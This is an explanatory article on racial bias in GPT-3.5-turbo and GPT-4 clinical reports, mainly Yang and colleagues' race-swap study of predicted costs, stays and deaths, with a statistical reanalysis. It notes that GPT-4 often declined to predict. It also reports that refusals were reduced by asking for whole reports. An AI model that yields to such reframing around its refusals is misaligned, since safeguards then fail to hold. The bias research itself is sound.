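# Race and predicted hospital costs, length of stay and wording in clinical text written by GPT models

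## How researchers test whether a patient's race changes a model's output

Hospitals now use large language models to draft documents about patients. To test whether a patient's race affects those drafts, researchers give a model the same patient several times, change only the race, and compare the outputs. Two studies have done this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, had the models complete medical reports and found that they tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had these and two other models write discharge instructions for patients with HIV and found no major difference in wording or readability between racial and ethnic groups. The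 two results are compatible, since Hanna and colleagues compared language rather than predicted costs or lengths of stay.

### The models and the text they write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats, as *Conceptual Model Interpreter for Large Language Models* (2023) describes. The model predicts costs and lengths of stay in the same way, without looking up a price list or bed register unless someone connects it to another tool. If it continues "Expected hospitalized days:" with "7", then 7 was a likely continuation of the preceding text.

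The probabilities come from training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in public and licensed documents, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI did not disclose in the report how it built the training data, so outsiders cannot look up what the model learned about race and hospital care. They have to test it by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

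Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now obsolete. OpenAI shut down the study's March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo on 13 September 2024 and set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for its version of GPT-4, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. Researchers can no longer repeat the original experiment through OpenAI's standard service.

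Findings about GPT-3.5-turbo cannot be applied to newer, far more capable models without a new test. OpenAI's current frontier model is GPT-6.2 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Even the older GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 on a test of professional medical tasks, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

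The experiments concern case reports and discharge instructions. A case report describes one patient's history, examination, test results, treatment and outcome. Discharge instructions give patients leaving hospital advice on medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs. Hospitals already produce such documents with language models. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a product with shared templates for discharge summaries, patient instructions and clinical letters, and named Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the institutions adopting it. By September clinicians could query patient records within the product, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). If a chart states the patient's race, the model can therefore receive it without anyone typing it in.

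Ordinary safety checks are poorly suited to finding a race effect, because a reviewer who sees one draft for one patient cannot tell what the model would have written if the chart had listed another race. In one such check, OpenAI had reviewers examine 325 tasks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulated patient-record inboxes, and they rated 99% of its actions clinically safe, according to Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*.

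Hospitals use forecasts of cost and length of stay (the time a patient spends in hospital) to plan beds, staff and discharge dates. Insurers use them to set prices, reserve money for claims and identify patients who may need extra support. A forecast that changes with a patient's race may therefore affect how money and care are distributed. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point to a commercial risk algorithm that reproduced racial bias across millions of patients.

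### The race swap, step by step

A race swap, also called a counterfactual test, gives the model the same case again with only the racial cue changed. A racial cue is anything in the prompt that signals the patient's race, such as the word "Hispanic" in this invented record: "A 58-year-old Hispanic man with type 2 diabetes came to the emergency department after three days of fever and cough. His oxygen saturation was 91%."

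1. The researcher deletes "Hispanic" and anything else that gives away the patient's race, leaving "a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes".
2. The researcher makes four copies and inserts one label into each: Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. The age, the diabetes, the fever and the 91% stay as they were.
3. Each copy goes to the model in a new conversation, so that no earlier answer can influence the next. The instruction is the same every time, for example to complete a report that ends with an expected cost and an expected number of days in hospital.
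4. The researcher extracts the cost and the days from each report, compares them across the four labels, and repeats the whole procedure with many other patients.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a study of emergency care, puts the idea into a formula:

$$x_{ij} = x_i \oplus c_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the clinical case, $c_j$ is one inserted phrase, and $\oplus$ means adding the phrase to the case. Since $x_i$ is identical in every version, any difference between the outputs comes from the phrase or from chance.

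That triage study also ran each case with no phrase added. Yang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues compared only labelled versions with one another, so they could measure a gap between versions but not tell which label caused it. If a model predicts a stay of seven days for the invented patient as a White man and five as a Black man, an unlabelled version helps to show whether the word "White" raised the forecast or the word "Black" lowered it.

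The swap also has to leave everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues used GPT models to edit the text, with one prompt to remove race and another to add it. A model can reword other parts of a paragraph while editing it, so the four copies may differ in more than the label. Hanna and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping each patient's details in a table and changing only the entry for race and ethnicity.

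Young and Matthews trace the method to labour economics, where researchers sent employers résumés that were identical except for a White-sounding or Black-sounding name, then compared how many call-backs each group received. The test is much cheaper with a language model. Researchers can also give a model the same application again with no record of the last one, which they can't do with an employer.

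### Temperature and the need for several outputs

The same prompt can produce different reports on different runs, because the sampling step involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. The model first gives each possible token a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ then determines how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "Expected hospitalized days:", and that "5" has a score of 2, "7" a score of 1 and "10" a score of 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

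| Temperature | "5" | "7" | "10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

For the same patient and model, the output is "5" in almost every run at low temperature but in only about half of runs at high temperature.

Yang and colleagues generated the reports at high temperature. They found that a low temperature worked well when the models had to extract facts from a text, but that on open medical questions it made safe, generic answers more likely, such as advice to contact a healthcare provider. Those answers contain no cost to compare. To deal with the randomness of high-temperature output, they collected ten reports with usable predictions for each patient, label and model.

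Random differences also build up over the length of a report, because the model calculates each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen. If it happens to write "pneumonia" early in one run and "sepsis" in another, the treatment plans will differ, and so will the predicted cost and length of stay. An inserted racial label likewise shifts the probabilities of everything after it, so a single pair of reports can't show whether a difference came from the label or from chance.

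A single run per label can suggest a racial difference that disappears over repeated runs. In an invented example, a model predicts stays of 5, 7, 5, 10 and 7 days for the White version of a patient, and 7, 5, 5, 7 and 10 days for the Black version. The first run alone would suggest a longer stay for the Black patient, and the second alone would suggest the opposite. Over all five runs, both versions average 6.8 days.

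Hanna and colleagues instead generated one set of instructions per label and model for each of 100 hospital encounters. Averaging over 100 encounters reduces chance variation, so whole groups can still be compared, but this design doesn't measure how much the instructions for one patient would vary if the label stayed the same. Setting the temperature to its minimum would not have removed that variation. Young and Matthews cite work in which models changed their answers to identical prompts even under settings meant to prevent it.

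### Stated labels and indirect cues

Both central studies state the patient's race outright, but they use different labels. Yang and colleagues used Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, while Hanna and colleagues used African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White.

A patient's name is a less direct cue to race than a stated race. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses Q-Pain, a collection of cases about invented patients in pain. Each case has a slot for a stated race and another for a name. The names come from a published dataset on the demographics of first names.

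Young and Matthews give a reason for testing names as well as stated labels. Developers train models to respond carefully to characteristics such as race, so the word "Black" may trigger a guarded answer that a name would not. If so, a test that uses only labels could miss an effect that appears in everyday use, where the cue is often the patient's name. Tests with names and tests with labels can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

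A first name can suggest age, religion or social class as well as race, so researchers who use only one name per group can mistake an effect of that particular name for an effect of race. Young and Matthews used two names per group for this reason. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency triage, checked for the problem more directly by replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" in one condition. The researchers had classed both names as Black and female, so a change in output after that swap cannot be an effect of race or gender.

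### Difference, inaccuracy and harm

Reports of racial bias in language models often do not distinguish between the claims that the output differs by race, that it is less accurate for one group, and that it harms one group.

A race swap directly tests whether a model's output differs by race. It does if, over enough runs, the White version of the invented patient consistently gets a longer predicted stay than the Black version. Many researchers count such a difference alone as bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of 24 studies by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), defines demographic bias as "systematic variation in model outputs" based on characteristics such as race, gender or age.

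Measuring a prediction's accuracy requires a correct answer to compare it with. Suppose the model predicts a seven-day stay for the White version of a patient and five days for the Black version. If the real patient went home after five days, the prediction for the White version is wrong, and if he stayed for seven, the prediction for the Black version is. Researchers can't tell which is wrong from the swap alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the groups' predictions with one another and had no true costs or stays to check them against. Exam-style questions make accuracy easier to test because each has a known answer. Young and Matthews cite one such set, FairMedQA, on which the accuracy of twelve models differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

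A model's predictions can also be less accurate for one group even if changing a patient's race doesn't change the output. For example, a model that predicted a six-day stay for every patient would show no difference when race was swapped. If real stays averaged six days in one group and eight in another, its predictions would still be worse for the second group.

Harm depends on how the output is used. If a hospital reserves beds according to predicted length of stay, a patient with a longer prediction gets more days. If an insurer sets prices according to predicted cost, a patient with a higher prediction pays more. A model that predicts longer stays and higher costs for White patients could therefore disadvantage Black patients in the hospital and White patients at the insurer. Discharge instructions could harm a patient who misunderstands a harder text or doesn't get a warning that another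 version included. Hanna and colleagues measured the instructions' tone, reading level and word counts, which they describe as proxies for bias, but did not test the instructions with patients.

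## Predicted costs and hospital stays in reports by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Yang and colleagues varied the patient's race in 200 published patient cases and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for reports that ended with a predicted cost and length of stay. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a higher cost for the White version than for a version with another race in 57% to 60.5% of comparisons, and a longer stay in 57.5% to 63.5%. GPT-4's predicted costs differed less by race, but its predicted stays showed a similar trend. The GPT-3.5-turbo percentages are the same in the January 2024 preprint and the version published in *Communications Medicine* that September, but the team enlarged a separate test on patients who had died, and its results changed.

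### The cases

The cases come from PMC-Patients, a public collection of about 167,000 patient summaries. Zhao, Jin and colleagues built it from articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and describe their method in *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems* (2023). Their software looked for section titles such as "Case Report", copied whole paragraphs, and discarded any summary that lacked the patient's age or gender. About 1% of the summaries describe animals, so a sample of 200 would include about two, too few to affect the results much.

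These summaries are simpler and shorter than hospital records, averaging 410 words against 1,480 for the discharge summaries in MIMIC-4, a large hospital database that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. They focus on the disease that made the case worth publishing and leave out most of the patient's other illnesses. Over 60% of MIMIC patients have high blood pressure, while the most frequent condition in PMC-Patients, lung tumours, appears in under 4% of cases. A model reading a real chart would have much more information besides the racial cue, so the cue might affect its predictions less.

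Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the models saw the patients' symptoms and history, which are generally less rare than the final diagnoses. A team member with a medical degree checked ten randomly chosen conditions from the prompts and judged nine of them not rare. The sample is small, but the check makes it less likely that the results depend on rare conditions.

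A model that had memorised a case could repeat the actual outcome instead of predicting one. In early tests, GPT-3.5 reproduced some original reports word for word when given only the patient's details and condition. The researchers therefore took their 200 cases from the newest 1% of the collection.

The dates suggest that this worked. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for both models, which the researchers ran through Azure. Zhao and colleagues included articles up to 7 January 2022, about 14 weeks later. The newest 1%, about 1,670 summaries, would fit into those weeks if journals were adding about 120 a week. That is a modest rate, since the whole collection would have taken 27 years to fill at that pace. Any memorised cases that remained would more likely have hidden a racial difference than created one, because the model would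 tend to repeat the same facts in all four versions.

### From a published case to a predicted cost

First, a GPT model extracted each patient's condition and medical history from before treatment. The extracted text usually included the patient's age and symptoms, and very rarely the circumstances of the illness or injury. The model then removed any mention of race and added one of four labels: Asian, Black, Hispanic or White.

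The edited case went to the model along with a list of the nine sections that a clinical report should contain and an instruction to complete the report. Yang and colleagues chose the sections to expose differences at several stages of care:

| Sections of the report | What the researchers wanted to compare |
|---|---|
| Patient description; case history | Details the model invents once a race is added |
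| Physical examination; pathological tests and other investigations | Diagnosis |
| Treatment plan; expected cost in dollars without insurance | Treatment |
| Expected outcome; actual outcome; expected days in hospital | Prognosis |

The cost is the model's own estimate. The researchers considered calculating it from the treatment plan, but prices were not always available, insurance changes what a patient pays, and the plans were too varied to price by hand. Asking for the cost "if no insurance" at least puts every patient in the same billing situation.

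Each model produced 8,000 usable reports, ten for each combination of patient and label. Because the models formatted their figures inconsistently, GPT-3.5-turbo also extracted the numbers from the finished reports.

### Why the researchers asked for a whole report

When Yang and colleagues asked directly for a medical prediction, the models' safeguards interfered, but asking the models to complete a report produced fewer refusals. The researchers explain that both models are more likely to make a prediction when they are already generating information, and believe that a full report reflects the model's reasoning more accurately than a bare answer.

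The choice affects what the experiment measures, because the predicted cost depends on the case history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan that the model has just written. Suppose a patient has a cough and a shadow on a chest scan. If the model writes "lung cancer" in the White version and "tuberculosis" in the Black version, it will probably predict different costs, even if it would predict the same cost for both patients when they get the same treatment.

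The win rates therefore combine two possible effects of race, one on the illness and treatment the model describes and another on the cost or length of stay it predicts for them. Researchers could separate the two by writing the diagnosis and treatment into the prompt and asking only for the last two sections. The combined effect is relevant to a hospital that lets a model draft entire reports, but it could mislead a hospital that uses a model to predict the length of stay for patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

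### How often White patients received the higher prediction

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one group's predicted cost or stay is higher than another's, whatever the size of the gap. If race made no difference, each group would win about half the time. Yang and colleagues report these win rates for GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Comparison | Higher predicted cost | Longer predicted stay |
|---|---|---|
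| White v. Black | 59.0% v. 41.0% | 58.5% v. 41.5% |
| White v. Asian | 60.5% v. 39.5% | 63.5% v. 36.5% |
| White v. Hispanic | 57.0% v. 43.0% | 57.5% v. 43.0% |

The figures for White and Hispanic stays add up to 100.5%, so at least one is slightly wrong. The preprint has the same figures.

Every win rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, as would be expected if each of the 200 patients counted once. In that case, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a higher cost for the White version of 118 patients and for the Black version of the other 82. The article describes this gap as "18.00% more", which is the difference between the two win rates in percentage points. It doesn't measure the difference in predicted dollars.

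A group can have the higher predicted cost in most comparisons and still have the lower average. Suppose that, in an invented set of 100 patients, the White version's predicted cost is $100 higher in 59 cases and $5,000 lower in the other 41. The average predicted cost for White patients is then $1,991 lower. Nothing suggests that the real predictions were so lopsided, but a hospital or insurer would need to know the size of the gap in dollars or days to judge the consequences, and the percentage of comparisons in which one group's prediction is higher doesn't measure it.

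The researchers rank the groups White, Black, Hispanic and Asian when they combine cost and length of stay, and they find the same order in US health spending per person. But in the comparisons with White patients, the Hispanic versions did slightly better than the Black versions on both measures. Black patients must therefore rank second because of the comparisons among the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions.

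Yang and colleagues tested whether the gaps could be due to chance using two-sided z-tests, which check whether a difference in either direction is larger than random variation would normally produce. They give the sample size as 4,000 reports for each pair of groups, or 2,000 per group. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the sample size should be 4,000 reports or 200 patients. In their charts, a single asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or more, which is not significant by the usual convention, although in most articles it marks a significant result.

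### GPT-4 and the reports without a prediction

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and described its predicted costs as "more balanced" across the groups. Its predicted stays followed a trend similar to GPT-3.5-turbo's. They present the GPT-4 results in words and charts but don't quote win rates in the text, as they do for GPT-3.5-turbo. Their heading calls GPT-4 "fairer but less conclusive", though "fairer" fits its predicted costs better than its predicted stays.

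GPT-4 also produced far more inconclusive responses, which give no usable figure for cost or length of stay. It often declined to draw up a treatment plan or predict an outcome, and recommended consulting a healthcare provider instead.

| Model | No usable cost | No usable length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 29.5% | 38.3% |

At GPT-4's rate, a researcher would need about 16 attempts to collect ten reports with a predicted stay. The win rates exclude the other six or so attempts. This could distort the comparison if the model gave generic advice instead of a prediction more often for one group, or for different kinds of cases in different groups.

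For example, suppose a model is equally likely to predict a stay of 4 or 12 days for an invented patient, whether the patient is described as White or Black, but half of the 12-day reports for the Black version end in generic advice with no figure. The usable reports would then average 8 days for the White version and 6.7 for the Black version, although the model's predictions were the same. The researchers report the rates of inconclusive reports by model and not by race, so they can't be used to check whether anything like this happened. The risk is greater for GPT-4 because it left out more figures.

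### What the researchers found when they read the reports

The models also wrote three extra reports for every combination of patient, label and model, which the researchers read by hand. Three members of the team each took a third of the reports and compared them section by section across the four labels. For GPT-3.5-turbo they found problems in a minority of the 200 cases:

- In 16 cases (8%), the model showed bias when it restated the patient's information. In one example, it added a safari trip in South Africa to the history of Black male patients.
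- In 21 cases (10.5%), the diagnoses differed markedly between racial groups. Given identical conditions, the model could diagnose HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a White patient.
- In 11 cases (5.5%), White patients received significantly better treatment than the others. White patients with cancer were to have surgery, for example, while Black patients received conservative care in intensive care.

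Yang and colleagues also found more cancer diagnoses in the White versions and more severe symptoms in the Black versions. In cases without cancer, the model tended to give Black patients the more severe diseases. Cancer surgery is expensive and could help explain the higher costs for White patients, whereas more severe illness should normally make a Black patient's stay longer and costlier. The researchers attribute the higher costs for White patients to better treatment, but 11 cases are too few to account for a gap of 36 patients in the comparison with Black patients. Differences in diagnosis, or in treatments that the readers did not consider clearly better or worse, probably contributed too.

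The examples are more informative than the counts. An invented safari is a concrete error that a doctor could recognise in a draft, and it could lead to a wrong diagnosis, such as a tropical infection. The counts depend on the judgement of three people who were testing their own hypothesis. Each read a different third of the reports, so the counts can't show whether another reader would have agreed. The article also gives no count of cases in which Black, Hispanic or Asian patients received the best treatment, so the 11 cases don't establish how one-sided the treatment differences were.

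The reading has nevertheless influenced how others describe the study. A review by Omar and colleagues summarises it as evidence of fabricated patient histories and racially skewed diagnoses. Both did occur, but the fabricated histories appeared in about one case in twelve and the skewed diagnoses in about one in ten.

### Predictions for patients who had died

While reading the reports, the researchers noticed that the models tended to predict survival for patients who had done badly, so they set up a separate test to measure this. They searched PMC-Patients for summaries containing "passed away" or a similar phrase, used GPT-3.5-turbo to confirm that each patient had died, and had a model delete the sentences about the patient's condition at the end of treatment. After the same race swap, they gave the model the patient's condition and actual treatment and asked it to choose between "Patient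 died" and "Patient lived".

The preprint by Yang and colleagues describes 183 such patients, and the journal version 200. Both give the share of answers that predicted death:

| Version of the patient | GPT-3.5-turbo, preprint | GPT-3.5-turbo, journal | GPT-4, journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.5% | 56.9% | 31.8% |
| Asian | 58.8% | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| Hispanic | 59.7% | 59.4% | 33.1% |
| Black | 62.3% | 61.3% | 33.4% |

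The researchers interpret the lower rate of predicted deaths for White patients as a better predicted recovery, in line with the better treatment they saw in some reports. But every patient in this test had died, so the predictions for the White versions were the most hopeful and the least accurate. A doctor who relied on them could underestimate the danger to a White patient slightly more often.

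The racial gaps are small, at most 4.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.6 for GPT-4, although Yang and colleagues write of "significantly higher survival rates" for White patients in the introduction to the journal version. Each GPT-3.5-turbo figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even the larger gap could plausibly be due to chance if the groups are treated as independent samples. The groups rank in the same order in all three columns, but this adds little support that the differences are real, because the researchers drew the patients from the same collection and may have used many of them in both versions.

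The published numbers are also inconsistent. The journal version gives overall accuracies of 61.99% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 28.82% for GPT-4, but neither falls between the lowest and highest group accuracies, as an overall accuracy must. The four groups average 58.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 32.8% for GPT-4. In the preprint, the overall accuracy of 59.30% for GPT-3.5-turbo matches the group average.

The number of answers is also unclear. The journal version gives three answers per patient and label in one passage and ten in another. Ten answers for each of 200 patients would make 2,000 per group, so every percentage would be a multiple of 0.05, but the article's unrounded figure for White patients is 56.906077%. All of the unrounded percentages and the printed standard errors fit 724 answers per group for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,810 for GPT-4, which would be four and ten answers for each of 181 patients.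 The racial comparison in this test therefore probably used less data than the article states.

The gap between the models' answers and the true outcomes is much larger. GPT-3.5-turbo missed about four in ten deaths, and GPT-4 missed about two in three. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues attribute this to training with human feedback, which they say steers models towards desirable outcomes such as full recovery. They are more cautious in the journal version, where they add that deaths may be underrepresented in the training data and propose comparing models with and without safety training. GPT-4's tendency to avoid firm predictions may also have lowered its score, since an evasive answer doesn't count as predicting death.

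The test included only patients who died, so a model that answered "Patient died" every time would have scored 100%. The results can show that the models often missed deaths, but not how well they distinguish patients who will die from those who will live.

### Limits that the researchers state

The researchers name two limits in the preprint. They had no true costs or lengths of stay to check the predictions against, and they draw no conclusion about whether race is relevant to diagnosing or treating a disease. They note that critics blame race-adjusted diagnosis for contributing to health disparities, but that many assessments of disease risk still take race into account.

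In the journal version, Yang and colleagues add that they used no clinical records, although the case reports describe real patients. They acknowledge possible selection bias in PMC-Patients and say they limited the study to 400 cases partly because of cost and the labour of reading reports by hand. GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much as GPT-3.5-turbo at the time. They also say the study focused mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo, and all the quoted win rates and counts from the manual reading are for that model.

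The researchers published their code, the exact p-values and the numbers behind their charts. Others can use these to recheck the win rates without rerunning either model.

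## How strong the cost and length-of-stay evidence is

The published win rates support a racial difference in GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions, though less firmly than a test on 4,000 reports would suggest. If each of the 200 patients counts once, the White versions still receive higher predicted costs and longer predicted stays at rates not easily explained by chance. The gap between White and Asian patients is clear, but the gaps between White and Black patients and between White and Hispanic patients are each borderline.

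### The size of the gaps

Suppose a model predicts a higher cost for the White version of 118 patients and for the Black version of the other 82. The White win rate is 59% whether the two predictions always differ by $50 or always differ by $20,000:

| Difference for every patient | White win rate | Average extra cost predicted for White patients |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 59% | $9 |
| $20,000 | 59% | $3,600 |

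Yang and colleagues give no average gap in dollars or days in the text of their article, so it is unclear whether the gap is large enough to matter to a hospital, which could ignore $9 but not $3,600. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the same question in *FIRE-Bench*. One agent reported average gaps of $300 to $1,833 and 0.11 to 0.43 days, but none were significant after a multiple-comparison correction.

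A win rate also depends on how many reports go into each comparison. Suppose a racial label adds the same small amount to every predicted cost, and all other variation between the versions is random. Averaging more reports per patient reduces the random part but not the added amount, so the group with that label wins more often. If the random part is normally distributed, the same model and dollar gap that give a 59% win rate for averages of ten reports would give about 53% for single reports and 76% for averages of a hundred.

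Heart researchers face similar problems when they compare patients in pairs and count how often the treated patient did better. Leaving out ties exaggerates an effect, according to *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*. In one trial it describes, the treatment won 11,348 comparisons, lost 7,643 and tied 11,634. The ratio of wins to losses is 1.48 without the ties, but only 1.28 if each side gets half of them. Researchers can also set a margin so that a trivial difference counts as a tie, as described in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*.

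Ties could matter for hospital predictions too. The agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment found identical predictions in about 80.5% of its comparisons. If both versions got the same prediction for 161 of 200 patients, and the White version got the higher one for 23 of the other 39, the win rate without ties would again be 59%, even though the White version was higher for only 23 of all 200 patients. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they handled ties. Exact ties were probably rarer in their experiment, because they used a high temperature and had ten reports per version.

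### Counting patients instead of reports

Yang and colleagues based each significance test on 4,000 reports, but ten reports about one patient are not independent. If the word "White" makes a cancer diagnosis more likely for a patient with a shadow on the lung, it will probably do so in several of that patient's reports, though it may make no difference for a patient with a broken wrist. More reports on the first patient make the estimate of the effect on that patient more precise, but add little information about how common such effects are among other patients.

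Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this mistake "inflating the units of analysis". In their example, researchers measure ten people twice and look for a correlation. The correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant with ten people, but only 0.44 if the researchers treat the 20 measurements as coming from 20 people.

The same mistake affects tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a maths test of 250 questions, each in several languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the similarity between translations raised it to 1.62. A similar adjustment tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

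The half-point steps in the win rates are good evidence that Yang and colleagues counted each patient once. *Tools of the data detective* describes the GRIM test, which checks such figures using the fact that a given sample size allows only certain averages. For example, if 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average can be 6.96 or 7.00 but not 6.98. With 2,000 pairs of reports, a win rate could move in steps of 0.05 percentage points.

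The researchers probably combined the ten reports for each version, perhaps by averaging them, and then compared one result per patient. The article doesn't describe this step, but all six White win rates are multiples of 0.5%. If the researchers had counted pairs of reports instead, each rate would have had about a one in ten chance of being such a multiple, and all six together about one in a million. Comparing one result per patient could also explain why the White and Hispanic figures for length of stay add up to 100.5%, since one tied patient may have counted as a win for both groups.

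A test by patient compares the number of White wins, $w$, with the 100 that chance alone would produce on average among $n = 200$ patients:

$$z = \frac{w - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

For predicted cost in the White and Black versions, $w$ is 118 and $z$ is 18 divided by 7.07, or 2.55. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. The same 59% from 2,000 independent comparisons would give a $z$ of 8.05, and a probability below one in a trillion. The six comparisons by patient come out as follows:

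| Comparison | White wins out of 200 | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, White v. Black | 118 | 2.55 | 0.011 |
| Cost, White v. Asian | 121 | 2.97 | 0.003 |
| Cost, White v. Hispanic | 114 | 1.98 | 0.048 |
| Stay, White v. Black | 117 | 2.40 | 0.016 |
| Stay, White v. Asian | 127 | 3.82 | 0.0001 |
| Stay, White v. Hispanic | 115 | 2.12 | 0.034 |

All six p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the estimates are imprecise. When predicted costs for White and Black patients are compared, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 52% to 66%.

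### Allowing for several comparisons

If race had no effect and the six tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance about 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and strict way to account for multiple tests, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0083. The White-Asian gaps in cost and length of stay are both significant at this threshold. Both White-Black gaps narrowly miss it, and the White-Hispanic gaps miss it by more.

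The result depends on the choice of correction. All six gaps would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of accepted findings that are false. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) considers this kind of correction appropriate for a limited set of exploratory tests. But six may be too few tests to correct for. Four racial groups form six pairs, so two outcomes and two models allow 24 comparisons. Only the White-Asian gap in length of stay would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 24.

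The main claim by Yang and colleagues is about White patients compared with everyone else, so one test per outcome is enough. If the race label had no effect, the White version of a patient would be equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth of the four versions. It would rank above an average of 1.5 of the other three, so the expected total over 200 patients is 300 comparisons in which the White version ranks higher, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The White versions ranked higher in 353 comparisons on cost and 359 on length of stay, which gives $z$ values of 3.35 and 3.73, and p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0002.

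Both p-values stay below 0.01 after a correction for eight possible results, since any of the four groups could have ranked highest on either outcome. Comparing the White versions with only the Black and Hispanic ones still gives a $z$ of 2.77 for each outcome, so the Asian versions don't account for the whole effect. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White label in these cases, but the evidence about any single pair of groups is weaker. The calculation assumes one result per patient and few or no ties.

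The six gaps are related, so they shouldn't be counted as six separate confirmations. All three comparisons for each outcome use the same White reports, so if those reports happened to contain unusually high costs, all three cost gaps would widen. The two outcomes are also linked, because a longer stay usually costs more.

The claim that GPT-4 is "fairer" requires a direct test of the difference between the two models. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't establish that the two effects differ. Yang and colleagues describe tests that compare racial groups within each model, but none that compare the models with each other. Suppose the win rate for White over Black patients on cost were 53% for GPT-4 and 59% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With 200 patients and independent results, that difference would have a $z$ of only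 1.2.

Testing more patients would resolve most of these doubts, while generating more reports for the same 200 patients would help much less. With 200 patients, a win rate has to reach about 57% to pass even the uncorrected threshold, so a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. With 1,000 patients, a 57% win rate would give a $z$ of 4.4 and remain significant under any of the corrections above.

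### Predicted deaths

The evidence for a racial difference is weaker in the separate test on patients who had died. If GPT-3.5-turbo's answers for the White and Black versions were independent, the gap of 4.4 percentage points would have a standard error of 2.6 points ($z = 1.7$, $p = 0.09$). GPT-4's gap has a $z$ of 1.0.

Both sets of answers concern the same patients, so they aren't independent. A paired test, which measures how the answer changes for each patient, could detect smaller differences. Miller recommends pairing for this reason, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that it can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. But repeated answers about one patient also tend to be similar, so they contain less information than the same number of answers about different patients.

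For simplicity, suppose the test covered 181 patients, as the published percentages suggest, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer all four times for each version. The gap between the White and Black versions would then be eight patients. If only eight predictions changed with the label, all from survival to death, the p-value would be 0.008. If 30 changed from survival to death and 22 from death to survival, the gap would still be eight patients, but the p-value would be about 0.27. Yang and colleagues don't report how many predictions changed in each direction, so either result is possible.

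Every patient in this test had died, so a lower predicted death rate for White patients is a larger error, and even a well-established gap would not mean that the model served them better. Yang and colleagues connect the lower rate with the model's tendency to give White patients more comprehensive treatment. That can't explain the gap in this test, because the prompt already contained the treatment the patient had received, whatever the race label.

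Greater optimism about White patients could still make the predictions more accurate for those who survive. If a model predicted death less often for every White patient, it would miss more deaths but wrongly predict death for fewer survivors. Researchers would need a sample with both survivors and patients who died to find out which racial group gets more accurate predictions overall.

### Missing figures, edited cases and manual reading

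Yang and colleagues collected ten usable reports for every patient and label, so each group contains the same 200 patients and none has sicker patients than another. Excluding reports that lacked a figure could still distort the comparison.

Overall, 18.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's reports gave no usable length of stay. Suppose that rate held for Black versions and the missing predictions would have been two days longer than the usable ones, while those missing for White versions would have been no different from the rest. The usable reports would then understate the average predicted stay for Black patients by about 0.4 days. That is close to the largest gap in days that the agent in *FIRE-Bench* reported, so excluding inconclusive responses could matter even at GPT-3.5-turbo's lower rate.

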